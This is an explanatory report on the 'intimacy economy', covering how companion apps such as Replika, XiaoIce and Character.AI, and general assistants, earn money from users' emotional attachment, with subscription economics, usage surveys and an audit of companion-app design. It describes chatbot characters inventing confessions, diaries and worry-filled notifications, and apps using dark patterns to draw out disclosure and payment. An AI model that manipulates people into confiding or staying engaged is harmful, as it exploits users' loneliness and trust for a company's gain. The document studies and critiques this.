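# The intimacy economy: how AI companies profit from emotional closeness with users

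## From attention to intimacy as a source of profit

The intimacy economy is a market in which people share personal and emotional information in exchange for services that feel close and tailored to them, and companies profit from the bond. Writers mostly apply the term to chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. Writers usually contrast the intimacy economy with the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time and sell it, mostly to advertisers. They disagree about whether the intimacy economy is replacing the attention economy, and some doubt that the two are distinct.

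Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Microsoft engineers Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) printed excerpts from about two months of one man's conversations with it. In the first session he asks what it can do and whether it is human. Within two weeks he is talking about a manga he likes, and at four weeks he asks what kind of boys girls prefer. By week seven he chats with it almost daily and tells it not to stay up too late. Two weeks later he tells it that a woman has just turned him down. XiaoIce replies that someone rejected it today too, asks what she said, and tells him he is smart, cute and handsome. According to the engineers, XiaoIce had by then become his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to.

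He bought nothing in that exchange, but Microsoft gained a user with a reason to come back and information about him. When XiaoIce recommends a song in another conversation and learns the user's taste, Zhou and colleagues describe the result as "knowledge that would lead to more engagement in the future". A company learns much more about a user from a recent heartbreak than from a favourite singer. The engineers picked these excerpts to show the system at its best, so the excerpts are better evidence of Microsoft's aims than of what most users did.

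### Why people confide in a program

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intimacy. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) follows Parks and Floyd's 1996 research in defining it as emotional closeness, which people typically show through self-disclosure (telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings), help and support, shared interests, and saying outright that they feel close. For chatbots, the paper adds familiarity as a condition, because a program that loses track of a user's routine and past conversations breaks the connection.

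In 1973, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, the standard account of how closeness grows. In this theory, a relationship deepens as people talk about more topics (breadth) and more private ones (depth). Breadth tends to come first, because jobs and hobbies are much easier to talk about than painful memories, and how much people disclose depends partly on how the listener responds. The man who talked to XiaoIce followed this pattern closely, moving from small talk to comics, then to girls, and then to a rejection that had happened minutes earlier.

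Between people, though, disclosure usually goes both ways. XiaoIce had nothing to disclose, since nobody had turned it down, but it replied with a matching confession. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe simulated vulnerability and acts of sharing as ordinary design techniques in companion products.

Horton and Wohl's 1956 concept of the parasocial relationship, the one-sided closeness that audiences feel with a media figure, only partly fits chatbots. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, object that a television presenter never answers, whereas chatbot users shape the companion's personality, negotiate boundaries with it and come to see the result as a shared history. The conversation does seem to go both ways, but it is less clear that the risk does, since, as Muldoon and Parke point out, only the user can be hurt.

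### From ELIZA to Character.AI

People confided in chatbots long before anyone made money from it. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a crude program called ELIZA. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template and put one of the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep "hate" and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

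Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained why he had made the program imitate a psychotherapist. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the doctor has a reason for asking, not that the doctor knows nothing about boats. That assumption preserves the "sense of being heard and understood", so with ELIZA most of the understanding came from the user.

The best-known transcript, in which a young woman tells ELIZA that her boyfriend finds her depressed, is less reliable evidence than its fame suggests. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, found earlier versions with different lines in MIT's archives and suspect that Weizenbaum assembled the published one from several conversations. They have more confidence in the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, yet asked him to leave the room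 after typing a few sentences to it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, other users also still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum had explained that it understood nothing. The secretary was reportedly outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs, but this anecdote is second-hand, from a Seton Hill University page that credits the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, and it does not appear in the passages of Weizenbaum that Berry and Ciston quote.

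With XiaoIce, Microsoft made this accident a design goal. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes a new class of "social chatbots", which developers built to meet needs for communication, affection and belonging rather than to pass for human in a test. To choose XiaoIce's persona, Microsoft's engineers went through the conversations of millions of people and marked users who did not swear or bully as desirable. Most of these users were young women, so the engineers gave XiaoIce the persona of an 18-year-old girl. Zhou and colleagues report 660 million "active users", but they use the phrase to mean subscribed accounts, so the figure does not show how many people confided in XiaoIce.

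Replika followed in 2017. It gives each user a single companion of their own, which keeps a diary and always takes the user's side. *Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Replika had two million users in 2018 and more than ten million by 2021. Character.AI, which opened in 2022, instead lets users create the characters themselves and share them with others. Basic use is free, and a subscription buys extras such as better memory.

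Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, chatbots sold mainly for an ongoing relationship with an artificial character. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose assistants, sold for many tasks, though some people also use them for companionship. Muldoon and Parke exclude assistants from their analysis because they consider the financial incentives behind them "markedly different". But when Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people with long-running AI companions, they found that people had formed these relationships on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as well as on Replika, Nomi and Kindroid. An account of the intimacy economy therefore has to cover both kinds of product, without assuming that what is true of companies selling companion apps is also true of those selling general-purpose assistants.

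### The economy of attention

The idea behind the attention economy comes from a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon on how to design organisations. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon observes that lettuce becomes scarce as rabbits multiply. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that the receiver bears most of the cost, and he used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time.

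Simon wanted managers to protect attention as a scarce resource. He thought a good information system should take in more information than it puts out, so that people have less to read. Advertising-funded social media companies instead gather this scarce attention and sell it. Søgaard and colleagues describe how dance videos on TikTok and angry outbursts on Facebook keep people watching while the platforms show them advertisements that advertisers pay for. This business doesn't require users to feel close to the platform or to tell it anything on purpose.

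### Five names, and two different customers

Several writers have concluded that chatbots change this business, and each has given the change a name. It is unclear who coined the phrase "intimacy economy". Bertram (2023), a marketing consultant, asked in the title of the blog post *Power of AI in Cultivating Meaningful Connections* whether the attention economy was becoming an intimacy economy. The scholarly version came from *The AI-mediated intimacy economy* (Bozdağ, 2025), which defines it as a market system in which people exchange personal and emotional data for experiences that cater to their psychological needs. Its account is the broadest, covering healthcare and "grief tech" as well as companions. It also proposes that the law recognise emotional data as intellectual property.

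Two years earlier, Søgaard and colleagues had written about "intimacy capitalism" in a Danish newspaper, focusing on persuasion. If a former colleague said her new headphones were the best she had ever tried, most people would give her opinion more weight than a bus-stop advertisement. A chatbot that has earned someone's trust would be in the colleague's position. Closeness makes a person easier to influence, whether the message concerns headphones or an election.

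Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn go further in *Beware the Intention Economy*, published in the Harvard Data Science Review in December 2024. Advertisers today buy attention, either now (a slot beside a search result) or later (next month's billboard). Chaudhary and Penn expect them to bid for plans that people are still making. Their example is an assistant that recalls a user's complaint about overwork and offers to book the film ticket they had discussed. The University of Cambridge, where both researchers work, cited as early signs a 2023 OpenAI blog post asking for data that expresses human intention and an Apple framework for predicting what users will do next. These show that companies are interested in intent, but not that a market for it exists, and Chaudhary and Penn call the intention economy "more aspiration than reality".

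The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group known for criticising social media, prefers the term "attachment economy". Its *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) credits the argument to the researcher Zak Stein, who holds that AI systems exploit the human capacity for bonding, whereas social media exploited focus. Stein has analysed dozens of cases in which chatbot users suffered serious psychological harm. Such cases can show that some attachments are seriously harmful, but not whether companies depend on attachment for their income. The labels are used fairly loosely, and Project Liberty's *AI's shift to the intimacy economy* (2025), a newsletter about the Center's work, uses "intimacy economy" instead.

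Muldoon and Parke's "cruel companionship" is the most developed critique. They adapt it from the literary theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" for the pursuit of something that promises happiness but makes it harder to reach. Their central idea is what they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox. People come to a companion app to feel less lonely, but its developer profits when they keep coming back, and so can profit from prolonging their loneliness. The developer also controls the relationship and can change the companion overnight. A user who accepts this as a substitute for people may stop practising the skills that human relationships need. Muldoon and Parke concede that the interests of company and user partly overlap, and that the dynamic does not affect everyone. Their article is theoretical; they argue that the incentive exists and draw on other people's studies for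 signs that developers act on it.

The five names reflect a disagreement about who the customer is. Søgaard and colleagues, like Chaudhary and Penn, see the customer as a third party that pays to influence the user. In the companion apps that Muldoon and Parke describe, users pay for the relationship itself, mostly by subscription.

### Whether anything is new

That difference matters for the sceptical view that this is the attention economy under another name. In *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a Conversable Economist post, the economist Timothy Taylor says he is "only partially persuaded". Much of what Chaudhary and Penn predict looks to him like better-targeted advertising, and Vance Packard had already described how business and politicians manipulate desire in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957.

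The objection is strong against the versions in which an advertiser pays. A chatbot that recommends headphones is a more persuasive form of advertising. The subscription versions may also come to rely on advertising. Muldoon and Parke compare today's companion apps to Google and Facebook before those companies turned to advertising, and note that Character.AI's 2023 pitch to investors did not rule out the same change. Subscriptions by themselves don't mark a new kind of economy either. Søgaard and colleagues quote Reed Hastings of Netflix, which grew on monthly fees, as saying "We're competing with people's sleep".

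In the standard account of surveillance capitalism, which Eom and colleagues take from Shoshana Zuboff, companies sell what they learn about people to outside advertisers. Eom and colleagues argue that companion companies mostly keep this information and use it to refine the model that users confided in. These companies sell continuity, meaning continued access to a companion that the user has come to rely on. A Replika subscriber who cancels may lose something that existed only between the user and the companion, whereas a Netflix subscriber loses access to a catalogue that anyone else can still watch.

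If intimacy is a source of profit distinct from attention, users' behaviour should show it. One user might spend two hours a night chatting idly with a dozen characters, while another spends ten minutes telling a single companion about the day. A company that sells attention should prefer the first user, while one that sells intimacy should prefer the second, provided that this user stays longer or pays more than the time they spend chatting would predict.

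### The loop as a hypothesis

Most of these writers assume some version of the same loop. A user discloses something, and the company's software uses it to tailor later replies. Tailored replies build attachment, a bond that makes the user want to return and feel distress at separation. Attached users keep using the product, which brings in revenue and further disclosures. The company can use both to develop a product that encourages users to disclose still more. None of the works above measures the whole loop, and any step in it could fail.

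ELIZA's users confided in a program that did little more than repeat their own words back to them, so people evidently do not need much tailoring before they confide. If Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, was right that users supply most of the understanding themselves, better personalisation might increase attachment less than companies hope.

It is unclear whether attachment leads to continued use or the reverse. The XiaoIce user was chatting almost every day by week seven and reported his rejection in week nine. Closeness may have kept him there, or he may have confided because he was already there every day. Someone might also confide, feel better and leave, as a good counsellor would hope. The engagement–wellbeing paradox rests on the assumption that this does not happen often enough.

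Users' emotional attachment does not necessarily make a company money. Many attached users pay nothing, and on a flat monthly fee, heavy users bring in no more than light users but cost more to serve because every reply uses computing power. Data from intimate conversations is valuable only if engineers can use it to improve the replies. With a general-purpose assistant, it is hard to tell how much revenue comes from the bond, because someone who pays for help at work and also confides in the assistant might well have paid for the help alone.

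## How companies earn money from emotional closeness

Noé Campo, a developer in Paris, built the companion site Seewa AI in three weeks. Users get ten free messages a day and need a subscription, at $12.49 or $24.99 a month, to send more. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo says in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). He calls turning users into subscribers "the ugly part". Campo reads users' conversations and has noticed that people share their daily lives with the characters and get attached to them. But when the Bureau spoke to him, Seewa had nearly 400 users and earned roughly $100 a month, so at most about eight of them were paying.

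Most of the larger AI companies charge a monthly fee, and many also sell extras or advertising. Companies earn more from a different kind of user with each of these.

### What a subscriber is worth

A company that lives on subscriptions cares mainly about how long people keep paying. The usual measure is lifetime value, the total profit it expects from one customer before that customer leaves. In its simplest form:

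lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

A subscription's margin is the fee minus the cost of serving the customer. Churn is the share of subscribers who leave each month. If 20% leave every month, the average subscriber stays for five months (1 ÷ 0.20). A hypothetical app with a margin of $8 a month would then earn $40 from each subscriber. If a warmer character reduced churn to 15%, it would earn about $53. To gain as much by raising its price, the company would need a margin of about $10.67 a month, with no increase in churn.

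The formula is rough because it assumes that the same share of subscribers leaves every month, when new subscribers usually quit faster than old ones. But it shows why a company would pay engineers to make users feel close to a character, if that closeness reduces churn.

A company can also earn money quickly from users who soon leave. RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app developers, found that AI apps with low retention tended to be newer, charge by the week, set higher prices and offer no free trial. It compared this to a playbook for "turning a spike in attention into revenue quickly", but warned that the pattern does not prove causation. An app that made $8 a week from each subscriber and kept them for five weeks would also earn $40 per subscriber, without needing them to become emotionally attached.

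### Why long conversations cost money

When subscribers pay a flat fee, the computing costs of heavy use reduce the company's margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a subscription costs $12 a month, store fees and overheads take $2, and an hour of chat costs the company ten cents in computing. A user who chats for 20 hours a month leaves the $8 margin used above, while one who chats for 60 hours leaves $4. At 20% monthly churn, the heavy user is worth only $20 in total, and the company recovers the cost of the extra hours only if they cut that user's churn to 10% or less.

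A subscription company, like a gym, profits most from people who keep paying but rarely use the service. A company that sells advertising profits more from heavy users, as long as an hour of adverts brings in more than the computing costs. If adverts bring in 15 cents an hour and computing costs 10 cents, the company makes $1 a month from someone who chats for 20 hours and $3 from someone who chats for 60. It therefore has a reason to keep people chatting for longer.

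Minh Luong, who built and has since sold OpenCharacter, a companion platform with 100,000 users, told the Bureau that the aim was to "just maximise engagement". His average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. One explanation for this aim is that engagement can lead people to subscribe. On Seewa, for example, users have a reason to pay only if they want an eleventh message. HereHaven, a Canadian platform, instead gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several simultaneous chats with the same character.

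Computing costs also limit how long a company can afford to let users grow attached before charging them. E-Commerce Times reports that many AI apps have cut back their free versions, shortened trials and added more expensive tiers to cover their costs. Nearly half of all apps now use trials of four days or less. Yet 42.5% of people on trials of 17 days or more went on to pay, compared with 25.5% on short ones. Those figures cover apps in general, and the difference may arise because better apps offer longer trials. Computing costs are also growing as people use AI apps more. Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use, projected that time spent on generative AI apps worldwide would more than double in a year.

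### Memory, voice, sex and coins

Companies charge for many of the features that make a companion feel close. Ruchica S (2026) reports in *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* that Replika sells its Ultra tier as a way to get "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection". Replika's other paid features include relationship status, voice messages and background calls. Eom and colleagues list better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content among the features that Replika and Kindroid charge for. Character.AI's subscribers get better memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without adverts.

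Of these, memory depends most on what users have already confided. It is worth little on the first day but a lot after a year of sharing personal things, so the people who have disclosed the most have the most to gain by paying.

Emotional use also seems to be more common in voice conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 to look for signs such as affectionate language or attempts to relieve loneliness. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. People who want company may choose voice, so the comparison doesn't show that a company can create attachment by selling voice.

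Sexual content draws visitors, but they may not be loyal. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that romantic and sexual sites receive 44% of British visits to companion websites and 30% of visits worldwide. Their users spend less time per session and return less often than users of mixed sites, which also offer coaching and personal support. The paper suggests that the products are not yet good enough to meet the demand. If these users also cancel more often, the sites have to earn more from each customer or earn it sooner.

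Some apps also sell coins or gems that users spend on extras. Users can then spend more than a monthly fee, and the company can charge for each additional picture or message. Heavy users, who are the least profitable under a flat fee, can therefore become the most profitable. Published revenue figures rarely separate this income from the rest. Linky AI's developers took in $700,000 through in-app purchases in one month, according to Sensor Tower figures in Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, but in-app purchases usually include subscriptions bought inside the app as well as coins.

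### Advertising to the people who don't pay

Campo's handful of subscribers is not unusual. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites an estimate by Deepsee.io, a firm that vets advertising space, that fewer than 5% of companion-app users subscribe. Deepsee.io's study drew on store data for 4,346 companion apps (PPC Land, 2026). Store listings do not show who subscribes, so the estimate is best treated as a rough upper limit. Even at 5%, each Character.AI subscriber paying $9.99 a month would have to cover the computing for 19 people who pay nothing. Rijo concludes that pressure to carry advertising is built into the business.

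Some of that advertising now runs inside the conversation. Kontext, a start-up that matches adverts to what users are discussing, raised $10 million in April 2025. PubMatic connected automated advertising sales to these conversations that December, and Taboola opened its own system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. The research firm EMARKETER, however, expects more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go on adverts beside AI content, not inside chats. Character.AI can profit both from selling adverts and from users who pay to remove them.

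These sums are small for now. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, finds that essentially all consumer AI revenue has come from subscriptions or usage charges. Moore thinks this has probably held back adoption and that the industry may need advertising. That view suits the publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies.

### Selling continuity

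Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism does not fit companion apps well if advertisers are not the main customers. Eom and colleagues still use her idea of a "behavioral surplus", the data that companies gather beyond what they need to run the service, because people tell a companion far more than any one conversation requires.

But when a companion company uses this surplus to refine its model instead of selling it to advertisers, the model gets users to disclose more. In their view, the company also makes "users' reliance itself the object of monetization" by charging for continuity.

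Personal data can raise a user's lifetime value in different ways. The advertising company Zuboff describes uses it to raise its margin, because advertisers pay more for an audience described in more detail. A company that sells continuity uses it to keep users from leaving. What users have confided is valuable to that company mainly because they would lose a companion that knows it if they left.

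The argument is persuasive about the incentive, but less so about what people are buying. Many users can keep talking to their companion for free, so subscribers are often paying for a better relationship rather than for the relationship itself. The argument is strongest where memory is the paid feature, because anyone who cancels goes back to a companion that remembers less.

Companies also change or withdraw the companions they supposedly sell as lasting. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model to which some users had grown attached. Eom and colleagues can explain OpenAI's decision, because companionship is incidental to ChatGPT and the company had other priorities. They expect a company whose product is the bond to have more reason to protect it, but Replika was such a company and made its change anyway. The 20 people they interviewed, all recruited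 through Reddit communities, can describe how much they rely on a companion, but not how much of a company's income depends on that reliance.

### A small market beside the assistants

The most widely quoted market figures come from Appfigures, a firm that estimates app-store sales and gave the figures to the news site TechCrunch in August 2025. As Rijo reports them, 337 companion apps were earning revenue in mid-2025, and 128 of those had launched that year. By July 2025, users had downloaded companion apps about 220 million times and spent $221 million on them. They spent $82 million of that in the first half of 2025, 64% more than in the first half of 2024.

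Revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18. Subscribers may have been staying longer, but higher prices or a slowdown in new downloads could also explain the increase. The top 10% of apps earned 89% of the revenue. If that share holds for cumulative revenue, about 34 apps had earned an average of nearly $6 million each since launch, and the other 300 or so had averaged about $80,000 each.

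Rijo also gives a newer figure of $162.8 million for 214 romantic and adult apps in the first half of 2026. That is about twice what Appfigures counted for all companion apps in the first half of 2025, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of the category.

ChatGPT's mobile app earned $1.35 billion from January to July 2025, according to Appfigures data in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Mobile App Revenue Increases Sixfold Since 2024* (2025). Its average monthly revenue was about 14 times that of all the companion apps combined. The app's lifetime revenue had reached $2 billion, nine times the companion apps' total, according to Appfigures' *This Week in Apps*. These figures cover only app store sales. OpenAI also sells subscriptions on the web and has other revenue, so its total income was larger.

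In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companion characters to Grok, its general-purpose assistant. Grok's app revenue reached a record $6.8 million in August, after store fees, according to Appfigures. It is impossible to tell from this figure how much the characters earned, because xAI had also added video generation and a new model, and Musk was promoting all of it heavily.

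The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, estimated that the UK's companion sector took in about £1.3 billion in 2024, the Bureau reports. That is several times what Appfigures counted for the whole world over all years. Web payments explain some of the gap, and the institute may use a wider definition or include sales abroad. But a linked analysis found that British users make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to companion sites. If that held all year and British users supplied all the revenue, each visit would have to bring in between £1.20 and £2.40 on average. That is a lot for products that most people use for free, so the estimate looks too high, though the store counts are certainly too low because they leave out the web.

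### How many people use chatbots for company

Companion apps may be a small business, but many people confide in general-purpose assistants instead. Estimates of the share of people who use AI for companionship range from 4% to about 80%.

The highest estimate comes from the Autonomy Institute, another British research organisation, which found in 2025 that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion, according to the Bureau. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27% of American adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with chatbots.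 A third of those, or about 9% of all American adult internet users, think of the chatbot as a friend. The lowest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In its February survey, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Elon University describes people who confide in a chatbot, seek advice on important life issues or rehearse a difficult situation with it, while Pew Research Center's question used the word "companionship". Pew's sample also includes adults of every age, most of them well over 22. Gallup's figures may include people who tried AI companionship only once. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, describes the German share in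 the Gallup survey, also a third, as people who use AI as an emotional companion or have ever done so. In most countries, Gallup's respondents were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one.

The companies' own studies of chat logs give much lower numbers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, more than 70% of use was unrelated to work by July 2025, yet relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning prompted by an emotional or psychological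 need. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

Surveys count people, while log studies count messages or conversations. If 100 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 33 of them turn to it for company three times each, a survey would report that 33% use it as a companion. The logs would contain 99 such conversations out of 10,000, or about 1%, and both figures would be right. A small share can also be a large number, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is nearly 50 million.

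The log studies are also incomplete. Anthropic excluded conversations about writing stories and fictional dialogues, as well as role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. Claude's training discourages romantic role-play, so its logs are a poor guide to how many people want it. Neither company's figures cover Character.AI or Replika, which are built for companionship. Both companies also have an interest in showing that emotional dependence on their products is rare, and only they can examine the logs at this scale.

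Estimates of emotional use also depend on definitions. OpenAI now sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing, and counts a message as expressing only if the user shares views or feelings without seeking information or action, so a question about how to get over a divorce counts as asking. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026, users sought advice on what to do in their own lives. Most of the advice concerned health, careers or money, and only 12% of it, or about 0.7% of all the conversations, concerned relationships, so the 6% figure doesn't show that emotional use had doubled since the 2025 study.

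Averages also hide the users who matter most to the argument about attachment. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of ChatGPT users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If these users pay a flat fee, they could be loyal subscribers or simply expensive to serve, and usage logs alone can't show which.

Judging by spending records, AI assistants probably earn most of their revenue from people who want to get something done rather than from people seeking emotional closeness. In August 2026, 4.5% of American consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to Moore. The top tenth of spenders on consumer AI accounted for about half of all spending, and they disproportionately bought coding, productivity and creative tools.

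## Design features that encourage users to confide

Before a new Replika user sends a first message, the app gives them a long survey about their mental health and what they want from a companion. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) describes this survey in its audit of five companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. The researchers chose them from a list of more than 130 apps as the most widely used ones that simulate relationships and let users customise the characters. No single app uses every technique they found, but together the five show how an app can lead users from filling in a form to confiding in a character.

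### From the sign-up survey to the diary

Once the chat begins, the character opens up first. Across the five apps, characters claimed a connection with the tester very early, and they often expressed vulnerability or longing. Paradot also gives each character a job, a home city and a past. According to social penetration theory, people build up to such confessions gradually, but the apps' characters start with them. Users who respond with similar disclosures have begun to confide in the character.

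The apps also send users messages from the characters after they close the app. Some messages express worry that the user has been away, which invites the user to say how they are doing. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and stopping them required changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning on notifications.

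Replika's character keeps a diary that users can read. Its entries describe what the character did and thought while the user was away, though none of this happened. The auditors judged that some entries prime users to talk about particular topics and disclose more about themselves. A diary suits this purpose well because people normally show theirs only to someone they trust.

Replika, Linky and Paradot score users' relationships with their characters. Certain actions raise the user's level with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot users earn "relationship points". Users who want the next level have a reason to keep talking whether or not they feel close to the character.

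Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories from the conversation. When the tester tapped to see them, the app showed an offer to upgrade.

### What the auditors counted

One researcher followed a three-stage script to use the apps. In the first stage, they opened an account and created a character. In the second, they explored everything available without paying, including settings, shops and memory features, and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought some in-app currency and a subscription, tried the features these unlocked and followed the steps to cancel. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. The whole team annotated recordings of the first stage, and two people independently annotated each app's second and third stages before comparing notes.

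The auditors made 575 annotations. Many mark dark patterns, which are interfaces or messages that steer users into benefiting the company at their own expense. The auditors found 87 dark patterns in how the apps presented information, 100 in how they presented choices, and 89 that fitted neither group. They also recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation. The remaining annotations concerned stereotypes, erotic content and technical faults.

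| App | Dark patterns: information | Dark patterns: choices | Dark patterns: other | Human-like presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

The dark patterns mainly concerned money. Apps hid prices or let users start on a feature before revealing that it cost extra. Just over half of the 100 problems with choices came from lopsided design, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. These totals are therefore a poor measure of how hard an app pushes people to confide.

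The human-like presentation is more relevant. In 61 cases the character appeared to have feelings, desires or bodily needs, and in 46 it appeared able to act in the physical world, for instance by suggesting a coffee or a walk together. The auditors traced 84 of the 171 cases to text that a model had generated and 67 to the interface, and could not separate the two in the other 20. A company can say it did not intend some of the generated text, but it designs the interface itself.

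The counts are a rough guide to how the apps differ, because an app with more screens offers more to annotate and the annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted. They disagreed on about 6% of dark patterns on average and on 12% of those in the open-ended "other" group. The tester used each app only briefly, so the audit can't show what happens at high relationship levels or after months of accumulated memories. The audit dates from November 2025, and these apps change quickly. Most importantly, it examined only the apps' designs, so experiments are needed to test whether people confide more when a character confides first.

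### When the machine confides first

*Dialoging Resonance* (2021) cites evidence that people respond to personal disclosures with their own. In a study of online forums, replies tended to match the original posts in how much information, thought and feeling they revealed. Companies that make AI companions are betting that users will also reciprocate when a chatbot's disclosures are invented.

A 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding in a chatbot does people as much good as confiding in a person. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, some participants were randomly assigned to talk about their feelings about a concern, while others kept to facts. The 98 participants benefited as much from disclosing to a chatbot as to a human, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, and the benefit came from talking about feelings.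 But Guo, He and Quan (2026) point out in *Before Bringing It Up* that trained humans conducted all the conversations, including those that participants believed were with a chatbot. The experiment shows that people can benefit from confiding in what they believe is a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine can get them to confide by confiding in them first.

People don't seem to confide more just because the listener is a machine. In an experiment with 286 people, *Digital Confessions* found no difference in how intimate participants rated their own disclosures to chatbot and human partners.

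Yi-Chieh Lee's *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (2021) describes a four-week study in which chatbots revealed a lot about themselves, a little, or nothing. The chatbots' self-disclosure led participants to disclose more deeply throughout the study and increased their enjoyment and sense of intimacy. Partway through, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional with whom participants could share what they had written. Participants continued to confide in the chatbot as deeply as before.

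Lee hoped the technique would help counsellors, and other researchers have used it to measure stress. In Park, Park and Seo's *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, the program describes its own worries before asking students about theirs. Students who used it named the causes of their stress more concretely. The resulting stress scores were within one point of those from a standard questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for a chatbot that asked the same questions without disclosing anything.

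Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Better Data from AI Users*, are more open about the commercial value of self-disclosure. They argue that AI services now compete fiercely for data, and that a system needs users' self-disclosure to understand them. They placed talking animal-shaped robots in the homes of 31 Korean children who spent a lot of time alone, and analysed the results for 25 of them, aged 11 to 14, after excluding six who were distracted or uninterested.

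Sometimes the robot talked about itself ("I think I may catch a cold") and asked how cold the child thought it was. At other times it talked about the child ("you shivered!") and asked how cold the child felt, did both, or played something impersonal such as a news clip. Among children with a single robot, replies averaged 16 characters of Korean text after the impersonal message, 20 after the robot talked about itself, 25 after it talked about the child, and 38 after it did both.

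The researchers reported effect sizes as generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in results that a condition explains:

| Outcome | Robot talks about itself | Robot talks about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| How deeply children felt they had opened up | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| How much children felt they had expressed | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The robot's confessions made the children talk for longer but barely changed how deeply they felt they had opened up. Attention to the child had a much larger effect. Combining the two lengthened replies further, but when the robot was already talking about the children, its confessions added less to their sense of how much they had expressed. The researchers suspect that the robot then seemed too "chatty" to be a good listener. Even the larger effects call for caution, because the news clip used for comparison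 neither addressed the child nor asked a question, so any friendly question might have produced much of the difference.

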